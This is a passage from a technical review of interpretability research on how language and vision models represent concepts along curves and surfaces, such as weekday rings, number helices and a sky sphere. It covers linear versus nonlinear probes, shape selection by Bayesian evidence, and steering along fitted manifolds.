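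Better decoding does not always come with a larger share of the variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A high reverse R² is also not proof of learning. On two simpler image collections, random networks had a higher reverse R² than the trained one because nearly all their variance lay in a few dimensions.

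The random-feature argument applies most directly to quantities that are smooth functions of the input, such as a position in a picture. It casts less doubt on probes for release years, because a random network could predict the years of held-out titles only from cues in the wording. A model with random weights is a good control for such cues because it keeps the architecture and the number of dimensions fixed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) instead applies the same ridge probe to different representations of the same names. The paper acknowledges that this design can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and dimension.

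These tests work poorly for curves because they give low scores to any representation that isn't straight. If z runs around a full circle without noise, a line explains only 30% of the variance, even though the circle represents z perfectly. On the half circle, a line explains 83%, while the probe's R² is 0.986. Kutluozen and colleagues state this limitation and suggest nonlinear controls. When the concept value is known, one can replace z with spline functions of z in the reverse regression. This raises the explained share to 100% on the noiseless circle, but the share stays low in a random network where most of the variance is unrelated to z.

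If an untrained network's only input is z, all its activations are functions of z, and a sufficiently flexible curve can explain nearly all the variation in them. A good fit therefore shows that the activations vary smoothly with z, but only a comparison with an untrained network can show that training contributed to this.

### The case for staying linear

Flexible read-outs need a lot of data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tried to detect which of two demographic groups a sentence mentions, using activations from six language models. They compared a linear probe with a small neural network and a kernel method, which can draw curved boundaries. Across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, the median change in AUC relative to the linear probe was −0.068 for the kernel method and −0.015 for the neural network. The network beat the linear probe by more than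 0.005 in four settings, and the kernel method did so in none. The linear probe detected the group reliably in 69 settings, the network in 53 and the kernel method in 46.

Knowing the true shape didn't help either. In simulations on a sphere with noise in all directions, a decoder that used exact distances along the sphere had an AUC of 0.934 in a typical case, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. The noise was large enough to blur position along the surface as well as position in space.

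Hai and Li conclude that a nonlinear probe is worth trying only where the linear one falls measurably short of its predicted maximum. This is good advice for small samples, but their task has only two groups. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, a flat boundary is the best possible, whatever path might connect them. The result is evidence against flexible functions of the activation, but it is less relevant to splines, which keep the read-out linear and are flexible only in z.

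Some representations may also be nearly straight. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* applied PCA to the average activation for each value in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. It reports that, from the middle layers on, one component held more than 90% of the variance for bracket nesting depth and table column. Indentation needed two or three components to reach 90%, table row needed one to four, and number size needed four or five.

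The table columns are the convincing example, because a probe identified them with a test accuracy of 98% or more, whereas the bracket probes were right on only 53% to 57% of held-out tokens despite near-perfect training scores. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 are also nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands clearly apart. A single outlier is enough to put almost all the variance in one component, whether or not the other values are in order. A first component that explains most of the variance is therefore good evidence of a line only if the averages are also spread out along it in the right order.

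A model may also use only one direction of a curved representation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, by Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. At layer 13, a single direction carries the first number, and one attention head copies this number to the position of the second. There the two numbers occupy a plane in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream, each with its own direction. Replacing the activation's coordinates in this plane changed the model's answer about as often as replacing the whole residual stream at the next layer.

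The curve adds little to a linear probe for predicting how the model will compare two numbers, though it might still matter for a different task in the same model. Even along these directions, position can be a nonlinear function of the number, so numbers on a straight path may not be evenly spaced.

### Which nonlinear probes are principled

If a linear probe isn't enough, there are many nonlinear ones to choose from. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, narrow the choice with an argument about coordinates. They prove that, under mild conditions, the final-layer activations of two networks with identical outputs can differ only by an affine map, x → Ax + b, with A invertible. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, so a family of probes should be able to express the same functions after any such change.

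A second requirement, meant to keep the probes simple, is that the family consist of all weighted sums of some finite set of functions. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

The second requirement, closure under sums, excludes neural networks of a fixed width. A network with 256 hidden units keeps its form under an affine change of coordinates, since its first layer can absorb A and b, but the sum of two such networks generally needs 512 units. Someone who sees no reason to require closure under sums can accept the argument about coordinates and still use a neural probe.

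A quadratic probe clearly does better than a linear one for some concepts. If the target is whether two binary features agree, a linear probe does no better than chance and a quadratic one is always right. For subject-verb number agreement, Lee and Kondor first reduced the activations at the two words to 60 probe scores. A linear function of these scores had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 in three small models. A quadratic probe with a single product of two linear functions reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe, which includes every product of two scores, reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted, even in 60 dimensions. On raw activations with 4,096 entries, it would have about 8.4 million weights.

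A spline in z passes the test about coordinates without any of these products, because each of its read-outs is a linear function of the activation. The likeliest-value decoder also passes, because an affine change of coordinates transforms the curve and the noise covariance C together, leaving the distance weighted by C⁻¹ unchanged. Plain nearest-point decoding and any ridge penalty on the weights do depend on the coordinates. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers, where most curves have been fitted, may have different symmetries.

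### When a curve is worth fitting

The first step is to fit a linear probe. The second is to check whether a linear read-out can also predict, on held-out data, a second function of the concept value that is uncorrelated with the first. Modell's method looks for such a function directly. If there is one, the representation is curved, and a curve is worth fitting for any work on its shape, what later layers could read from it, or interventions, even if the linear probe has an R² of 0.98.

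If no second function is found, the next step is to compare how much activation variance a line and a curve explain. If the curve explains clearly more on held-out data, the path is probably straight but unevenly spaced, and rescaling z is usually enough. But with only a few hundred examples, a real second function is easy to miss, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the path is straight.

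Someone who only needs to decode a concept's value has less reason to fit a curve. A linear probe is the better choice unless the curve lowers held-out error by an amount that matters in the concept's own units. Comparing them means decoding the value with both methods, with related examples kept on the same side of the train-test split. Neither method should be trusted beyond the range of its training values.

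## Which shape it is, and which concept it belongs to

A spline can follow almost any smooth path, so a good fit doesn't show whether the path is a circle, a helix or some unnamed shape. To test for a particular shape, one can choose the basis functions in advance, such as a cosine and a sine for an ellipse, or those two plus a linear term for a helix. Such a curve has few weights to fit, so its predictions can be tested on values left out of the fit.

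Fitting a named shape can also keep detail that a smoothing spline removes. Suppose the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 contain one wave that repeats every ten numbers and another that alternates between even and odd. The spline's roughness penalty grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so a λ that halves the first wave leaves about 0.2% of the second. A λ small enough to keep both lets the spline pass close to each number's average activation, so it also fits the noise. If the two periods are fixed in advance, three weights per dimension are enough to fit both waves.

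### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers a and b between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation at the token for a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call the result a generalised helix, because several circles share one straight direction. They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in a Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. They added 100 because it was also prominent and because people write numbers in base 10. Since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a, only eight of the functions contribute. The activation at a can't depend on b, which comes later in the prompt, so the fit describes only 100 distinct points.

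They tested the fit with activation patching, which replaces an activation during a run. For example, they might run GPT-J on 12 + 30, replace the activation at "12" with the fitted helix's point for 57, and measure how much the logit of 87 rises (a logit is the raw score that the model later converts to a probability). For comparison, they inserted the real activation for 57, its first nine principal components, a fit without the straight-line term, and a polynomial of degree nine. For each replacement, the table gives the largest average rise at any layer.

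| Task | Real activation | Helix | Helix without the line | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

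For addition, the helix keeps 86% of the effect of the real activation, and removing its directions hurts the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran two strong controls. The helix beat the principal components when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. A free spline would predict the held-out numbers poorly, because it can't extend the even–odd pattern to numbers it wasn't fitted to.

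The comparison rules out a slowly bending curve. A polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 turns about twenty times between 0 and 99. The comparison is weaker evidence for the helix's particular periods, because no fit tried others. An arbitrary function of the units digit needs waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, and the helix has only three of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect "additional structure" because the helix did worse than principal components on three of the six tasks, and the missing waves may be part of that structure.

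The straight-line term is also less certain than the name "helix" implies. Over this range, a sine of period 100 explains 61% of the variance of a straight line, so either can partly replace the other in the fit. Removing the line lowers the addition score only from 7.21 to 6.83.

### Periods that mislead

A peak in a Fourier spectrum is a reasonable hint about which periods to try, but it is poor evidence of a shape. In GPT-J, the peak at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

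Fu and colleagues also prove that such a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to recover a number's remainder after division by T. For T = 10, the power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on how far apart the average vectors for the ten final digits are. The digits can still overlap if the vectors for numbers with the same final digit are widely scattered along the directions that separate those averages. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network) on the same text. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but a classifier could not recover the final digit from its vectors. A classifier using the transformer's vectors scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

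A shape can also fit a model's stored values well even though the model doesn't use that shape in its calculation. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that it finds the month six months after August by addition rather than by rotating around the circle. August is month 8, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 at around layer 18 and later converts 14 to February.

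The evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied in the other direction, the model answered the addition prompt with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle for the answer month becomes reliably detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A fitted twelve-month circle would therefore describe the months correctly but not how the model does the arithmetic.

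### Comparing shapes by their evidence

Kumar and colleagues, whose work on overlapping arithmetic quantities came up earlier, compare seven candidate shapes on one scale. They used the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark but read the activation at the final "=" of two-digit additions and multiplications, at five layers. For each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, they first kept only the directions along which its centroids vary more than chance. Within that subspace, a shape predicts an activation's coordinates y from the concept value z:

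y = Wᵀh(z) + ε.

Here h(z) lists the shape's basis functions, and the weights W rotate, stretch and place the shape. The noise ε is normal, with a variance that depends on z. The weights have a normal prior with mean zero and variance α.

A comparison of best fits would favour shapes with more functions. Kumar and colleagues instead average the probability of the data over all possible weights, in proportion to their prior probability. The result is the shape's evidence. Since the model is linear and normal, the average has an exact formula. For one coordinate, with its values for all examples stacked in a column y,

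log evidence = −½ yᵀG⁻¹y − ½ log det G + constant, where G = αHHᵀ + D.

H holds the basis functions evaluated at the concept values, and the diagonal matrix D holds the noise variances. The first term improves as the fit improves, while the second worsens with each added function because a more flexible shape spreads its probability over more possible datasets.

The baseline is a cubic polynomial, a smooth trend with no repetition. A named shape is selected only if its log evidence, summed over the coordinates, exceeds the baseline's by at least 5 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means the data are about 150 times more probable under that shape than under the baseline. For quantities with six or fewer values, the threshold is 10 nats. In the table, s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period.

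| Candidate | Basis functions besides the constant | Fits with the highest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωz, sin ωz | 4 |
| Open helix | s, cos ωz, sin ωz | 2 |
| Concentric | a circle whose radius follows a fixed formula | 0 |
| Torus | cos ω₁z, sin ω₁z, cos ω₂z, sin ω₂z | 230 |
| Ribbon | s, cos ωz, sin ωz, s cos ωz, s sin ωz | 1,208 |

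The ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value, ranks first in 1,208 of the 1,457 fits, and the torus ranks first in 230. These fits are not independent, because the same quantity appears at several layers and under three ways of preprocessing the activations.

The two leading shapes are also the two with the most basis functions. The evidence penalizes extra functions, but the penalty is small when there are thousands of examples. With 8,000 examples, noise variance 1 and α = 1, adding a function that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others incurs a penalty of about 4.5 nats per coordinate and gains about 4,000w² nats, where w is the function's fitted weight. A weight of 0.05 gives a net gain of more than 5 nats, although the function explains only 0.25% of the coordinate's variance. If the true curve is none of the seven, the most flexible candidate will therefore usually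 come first. The leads over the cubic are often very large (a median of 10,866 nats for the best-supported fits among twelve core quantities). They show that the cubic is inadequate, but they are much weaker evidence that the ribbon is right.

A torus is a surface with two coordinates that can vary independently, but the torus fits here have a single value z, which traces one curve on that surface. For a digit with periods 10 and 5, the curve is a closed loop that bends out of a plane. If the torus fits better than the circle, that means the digits don't lie on a flat ellipse, but it doesn't show that the model keeps track of two cyclic quantities.

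The results do not contradict the number helix either. The open helix in the table has one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has four and is not among the candidates. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted most of their helices at the number tokens themselves.

A free curve would be a more demanding baseline than a cubic. When a quantity takes a limited number of values, the most flexible curve has one centroid per value. One can fit the centroids and the named shape on half of the examples, then compare how much activation variance each predicts in the other half. If the shape predicts nearly as much as the centroids, its name is a fair summary. If it predicts much less, the shape is wrong or incomplete, even if it has the highest evidence of all the candidates.

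### Whose shape it is

When related concepts share directions, a curve for one may come from another, as with the bias from correlated concepts described earlier. Kumar and colleagues test for this by listing, before any experiment, the quantities from which written arithmetic computes each target. For the sum a + b, the list is a and b. They combine the subspaces of the listed quantities, with orthonormal basis R, and project them out of every activation:

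x − x̄ → (I − RRᵀ)(x − x̄).

Then they refit the selected shape and the cubic baseline, keeping the period, the noise variances and α fixed. They call the shape "owned" if its lead over the baseline grows, and "inherited" if the lead shrinks or stays the same. Of the 1,330 verdicts, 253 are owned (the 19% mentioned earlier) and 1,077 (81%) are inherited.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, the sum of the tens digits has a shape that belongs to the sum itself. This sum excludes any carry from the ones column, so it is 5 for 23 + 37. At layer 20, projecting out the two tens digits removed 70% of the variance in the sum's coordinates, yet the ribbon's lead over the cubic rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. This can happen when the cubic fits the removed part better than the ribbon does.

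A shape can survive the projection and still be called "inherited". If the projection halved every coordinate and changed nothing else, the shape would be the same, but its lead would shrink because the noise variances stay fixed, and the verdict would be "inherited". Among the core quantities, the fitted shapes correlated with the concept values about as strongly after the projection as before it, on average, even in the inherited cases. The 81% is therefore an upper-end figure for borrowed geometry, and a count of shapes that fall below the 5-nat threshold after the projection would be easier to interpret.

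Some quantities are almost certain to be classed as "inherited". The last digit of a product follows from the product of the two units digits, so its centroids are weighted averages of the centroids for those smaller products and lie in the space that the projection removes. All 30 verdicts for this digit were "inherited", as were all 217 for answer digits and carries. This follows from the arithmetic and would hold even if the model had a dedicated mechanism for the last digit. Each digit of an operand is also a function of that operand, but 33 of the 298 verdicts for operand digits were "owned", presumably because the projection covers only the directions that passed the test against chance.

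The opposite mistake comes from an incomplete list. The larger of two numbers equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2, but its list contains only a and b. If a model represents the sum and the absolute difference, the curve for the larger number could come entirely from them and still count as owned. Functions of this kind (the larger number, the smaller one and the two differences) account for 108 of the 253 owned verdicts. An owned verdict rules out only the listed quantities as a linear source of the shape's advantage.

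Kumar and colleagues then replaced part of the activation with its average and counted how many problems the model still solved. Replacing a quantity's whole subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, while replacing only the directions that the shape occupies, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four criteria: the quantity is decodable, its shape meets the strictest standard, the shape is owned, and its directions affect the output. That total depends heavily on the standard for shapes, since 103 cases had an owned shape whose directions affected the output.

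These interventions show that the directions matter, but not that the ribbon does, because any other curve through the same directions would give the same result. Testing whether the ribbon matters requires moving an activation along it, as the next section describes.

### Scoring shapes by distances

Another way to state a hypothesis about a shape is to say how far apart its points should be. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, choose a distance d(zᵢ, zⱼ) for every pair of concept values and look for a linear map W that reproduces it:

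Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(zᵢ, zⱼ)²)², summed over pairs.

For dates on a circle, d is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle. For a line, it is the difference between the values, and for clusters it is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. Minimising the sum directly takes a lot of computation, so they use an approximation in which classical multidimensional scaling turns the distances into coordinates and ridge regression predicts those coordinates from the activations. The score, called stress (S), is the squared error in the distances on held-out examples, divided by the sum of the squared target distances. They report −log S, so higher values are better.

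Tiblias and colleagues gave models short stories about three people and asked, for example, who did something first. Dates fitted a circle best, twentieth-century events a semicircle, and durations a line with logarithmic spacing. They caution that the logarithmic spacing may come from the durations they chose, which were spaced that way. When the question asked who did something in a particular season, the same dates formed clusters at the end of the prompt. A shape measured with one question may therefore not hold for another.

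The scores for different shapes are often close. For dates in the 3B version of Llama 3.2, −log S was 2.27 for the circle, 2.15 for the semicircle and 1.85 for the line. The method explains part of this. A circle's coordinates are a cosine and a sine, so testing for a circle amounts to fitting linear probes for those two functions. On a noiseless helix, (z, cos z, sin z), one linear map recovers a perfect line and another a perfect circle. Both shapes get zero stress, although the path is a helix. A low stress shows that a linear read-out W can produce the shape, but the activations may also vary in directions that W discards.

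To separate close scores, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fit on 500 bootstrap samples and tested the rankings. This shows whether a ranking is stable, but with enough resamples even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Their control with shuffled labels is more informative about whether there is a shape at all. Shuffling lowered −log S by between 1.6 and 2.1 for dates in two of the three main models. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B, the circle ranked first of seven candidates, but its score was only 0.07 above its score with shuffled labels. When the labels have only two values, every shape fits equally well, so the method can't choose between them.

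Comparing distances also works easily for surfaces. Tiblias and colleagues compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances measured along the Earth's surface for cities around the world. The sphere scored best in all three models tested. In Llama, it scored 2.29 and the runner-up scored 2.12. This supports the earlier suspicion that Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for latitude and longitude missed some curvature in the representation of world places.

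### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found a sphere representing the night sky. They put the names of 188 objects (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is". They ran the phrases through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and kept the first eight principal components at the last token. For each object, a linear regression trained on the other 187 predicted its position on the unit sphere.

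In six of the models, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65 to 0.85 and a median error of 12° to 21°. Random guessing on a sphere would give 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, but it could still state the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked, so a model can have this information without the sphere.

A regression onto a sphere could also succeed if the activations formed a flat star chart, because the two have similar coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore modelled the squared distances between the objects' average activations as a weighted sum of squared differences in five coordinates: the sphere's three, and the sky's equivalents of latitude and longitude. The sky's latitude is almost the same as one of the sphere's coordinates, so no test can separate those two. But its longitude jumps from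 360° back to 0° at a seam, which would put neighbouring stars at opposite edges of a flat chart. The weight on longitude was zero or negative, while the sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights. This rules out the flat chart within those eight components. The test is also better evidence of shape than a read-out alone, because it uses distances in the whole eight-dimensional space.

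They also checked for a three-dimensional map of space, in which more distant stars would lie further from the centre. Distance from the centre had no consistent relation to a star's real distance, even allowing for a distorted scale. Instead, distance from the centre depended mainly on whether the object was a star or a constellation.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich say that, to their knowledge, the sphere is the first curved feature manifold with more than one dimension that isn't a product of simpler ones. Tiblias and colleagues had reported a sphere for cities the year before, but they didn't run the test on distances in the full space.

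Two features of the design limit what the sky sphere shows. Leaving out Betelgeuse keeps Rigel and the constellation Orion in the training data, so the errors measure interpolation between close neighbours. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test. The prompts were also about what lies nearby, and the signal nearly disappeared from the top eight components when they used general phrases such as "X is known for" instead. Objects close together in the sky have similar answers to questions about what lies nearby, so the sphere may reflect the words the model is about to produce rather than a map it uses to produce them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich made no interventions, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations.

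## Steering along the curve, and testing the stretches between known values

A spline through the seven weekday averages includes a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. The fit alone can't show whether that point has any meaning for the model. Steering can help test this by putting the point into the model during a forward pass and observing the output.

### Two paths between the same averages

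Let c₀ and c₁ be the average activations for two concept values, and let t run from 0 to 1. The straight path mixes the two averages:

x(t) = (1 − t)c₀ + t c₁.

The curved path mixes their intrinsic coordinates, u₀ and u₁, and takes the corresponding point on the fitted curve s:

x(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Both paths start at c₀ and end at c₁. From Monday to Thursday, the curved path passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path cuts across the ring.

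Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B on their addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They took 50 steps along each path, put each point into layer 28 at the last token, and repeated this for 16 prompts. They used all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and 50 random pairs for each of the other concepts. At every step they recorded the model's probability for each concept value, with one extra class for all other tokens.

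On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any concept value.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues used their second spline, which passes through the model's average output distribution for each answer. The distance between two distributions p and q is

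D = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when they are identical. At each step they measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on this spline, and then added up the 50 distances. The table gives the totals, together with two other comparisons explained below.

| Concept | Total distance from natural outputs: curved / straight | Correlation with output distances: along curve / straight line | R² in the reverse test: optimised path / straight line |
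|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The curved path has the lower total for every concept, by a factor of 2.8 on average. For weekdays, though, both totals are small. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would have a distance of about 0.35 if the usual output for each day put all its probability on that day. With a total of 0.93, fewer than three of the 50 steps could have a distance that large. The gap is more serious for ages, where the average distance per step corresponds to an overlap, Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), of about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved one.

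The measure also favours the curved path because the output spline connects neighbouring days. An even split between Monday and Tuesday therefore counts as nearly natural, while an even split between Monday and Thursday does not, even though the model may rarely produce either on ordinary prompts. Goodfire describes the natural weekday outputs as seven clusters, with a path fitted through them. The straight path's clearer fault is that it produces unrelated tokens, which would look unnatural on any reasonable measure.

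The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the output spline. For all four concepts, distances along the activation curve correlate more strongly than straight-line distances. As explained earlier for ages, this is weak evidence of a shared shape, because both curves pass through the values in the same order. The ring's bend explains only part of the low straight-line correlations for weekdays (0.89) and months (0.53), since even on a perfectly round ring, straight-line distances have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances around it. The rest must come from something else, such as differences between the averages outside the plane of the ring.

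The surfaces gave similar results. For the nouns on a grid, moving along one intrinsic coordinate changed the model's position in that direction and had little effect in the other direction, while moving along a straight line again made the position jump. Distances along the surface correlated with output distances at 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances.

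### Starting from the desired output

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 target distributions along the output spline and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. They started from the straight line between the two averages and adjusted ten control points, within the first 32 principal components, to bring the outputs as close as possible to the targets.

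They scored the resulting path by its distance from the fitted activation curve:

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the path to the curve) / (squared distances from the path to its own mean).

The optimised paths were much closer to the activation curve than the straight lines were, although the agreement was only moderate for ages. The search did not use the curve, so this is better evidence of a link between activations and outputs than the correlations are.

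However, the score counts only the directions that account for 99% of the curved path's variance, so it leaves out detours in other directions. The targets also include the usual outputs for the values in between, so a path that has to produce "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" will probably pass near the averages for those days, even if the stretches between them have no meaning.

### A car in a valley

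The small video model represents a truly continuous concept, the position of a car in a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues took 20 steps between the encoder's activations for positions −0.4 and 0.4. The predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill when the steps followed the curve. When they followed the straight line, the car became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the end.

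The curve folds back so far that the two ends of the valley have similar activations. Straight-line distances therefore correlated at only 0.06 with output distances, compared with 0.99 for distances along the curve.

The frames are good evidence that the straight line is a poor route. They don't test interpolation very hard, because Wurgaft and colleagues built the curve from averages in 100 bins. The steps along the path are about 0.04 apart. If the bins cover the car's whole range, each is about 0.02 wide, so every step is close to a measured average.

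The reverse test is much less convincing here than in the language model. The video model outputs pictures, so Wurgaft and colleagues had to define a probability for each position, which they calculated from the activation's distance to points on the fitted activation curve. An activation that gives the desired probabilities will therefore usually lie near the curve. The optimised paths averaged a distance of 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines, but this mostly confirms that the search worked. The correlation of 0.99 has the same weakness.

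### Do the two paths change the same thing?

In the language model, the two interventions differed in more than the shape of the path. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the top 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation with a mixture of the two averages. The straight path might do worse because this replacement erases other information about the prompt.

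This difference should hardly matter for weekdays and letters. Their samples are so small that 64 components capture all the variation, and the steered prompts came from the same samples, so the curved path has nothing prompt-specific to preserve outside those components. Yet the curve's advantage is about as large for these two concepts (factors of 2.7 and 2.9) as for months and ages (3.0 and 2.6), so the difference is unlikely to explain most of the result.

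Oozeer and colleagues ran a matched comparison, steering the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28 and confining both paths to the same 64 components. The curve's advantage almost disappeared. The table gives their scores, which use the same kind of distance as the totals above but aren't comparable with them in size.

| Concept | Distance from natural outputs: curved / straight | Average probability of the target at the end of either path |
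|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 / 0.1014 | 0.05 |
| Months | 0.1152 / 0.1116 | 0.13 |
| Letters | 0.0232 / 0.0261 | 0.06 |
| Ages | 0.2076 / 0.1882 | 0.14 |

This is only weak evidence against the curve, because the final column shows that the steering did not work well, and two paths that barely steer the model will get similar scores. For weekdays, the most likely token was a weekday at only 4% to 5% of the steps on either path. Oozeer and colleagues had worded each weekday question in 21 ways, so the 64 components probably left out much more of the activation than they did in the original experiment.

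The result for ages is harder to dismiss, because the curved path made 95% of the intermediate ages the top answer at some point, yet its outputs were still slightly less natural than those of the straight path. Oozeer and colleagues think the spline through about 91 averages bends too sharply. A roughness penalty might help, but they did not test one.

Oozeer and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on which part of the activation they replaced. For weekdays and months, they tried 22 combinations of task and learned path within the 64 components, and none did better than the straight line. But a learned path that replaced the whole activation made a weekday or a month the most likely token at every step. They leave comparing the straight line and the spline in the full activation space for future work.

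Even that experiment would not show whether the curve steers well because it bends smoothly or because it passes through the averages in between. A path of straight segments from Monday's average to Tuesday's, Wednesday's and Thursday's passes through the same averages without the smooth bend. On the idealised ring of seven days, the segments are never more than 10% of the radius inside the ring. If this path steers as well as the spline, the spline works because it passes through the averages, and its shape between them hardly matters.

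### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the stretches between the weekdays directly. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at the weekday's own token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." In each sentence, they replaced the activation x with

x + s(u) − c,

where c is the average for the day in the sentence and s(u) is a point on the ring. This moves the activation around the ring but keeps the sentence's own context.

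If the ring represented a continuous quantity that later layers used, equal movements along it should have roughly equal effects. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output instead changed in seven steps, hardly changing near each weekday and changing quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother change.

They also measured how strongly the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence responds to tiny changes at layer 2, for points on, inside and outside the ring. The response was weakest at the seven weekdays, and these regions of weak response extended outwards from the centre like spokes.

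| Model | Response between days relative to response at days, for movement along the ring | Same ratio for overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The effect is large for movement along the ring but modest for overall sensitivity, and in GPT-2 XL it almost disappears. Gupta and colleagues interpret the minima as a sign of seven separate states, because earlier studies found that models respond less to small changes around the activations that real text produces. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify such activations.

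The steps and the smooth transitions can both be real. Using the weekday questions from the Wurgaft study, Gupta and colleagues found steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and a smooth change when they steered the answer position at layer 28. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation leads almost directly to a gradual change in the output probabilities. This would happen even if no real text produced the activations in between, so smooth steering near the output is poor evidence of a continuous representation.

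However, the comparison on those questions changes both the token and the layer. The weekday token represents the starting day, and the answer position represents the answer. Steering one token at many layers would isolate the effect of the layer.

The steps might also arise because later layers only need to know which day it is, in which case the model could store a continuous quantity and still respond in steps. Gupta and colleagues tested a narrower explanation, that the weekday names compete with one another in the output, by removing the 14 weekday tokens from the output before measuring the change. The seven peaks became smaller but remained, so this competition doesn't fully explain them. Testing what the positions between days represent still requires inputs with intermediate values.

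### Time of day

A point between Monday and Tuesday on the weekday circle could represent a time, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues suggested this after seeing that the plain weekdays sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer-30 activations into the plane of the circle. The early phrases lay towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. They concluded that the circle represents time as continuous.

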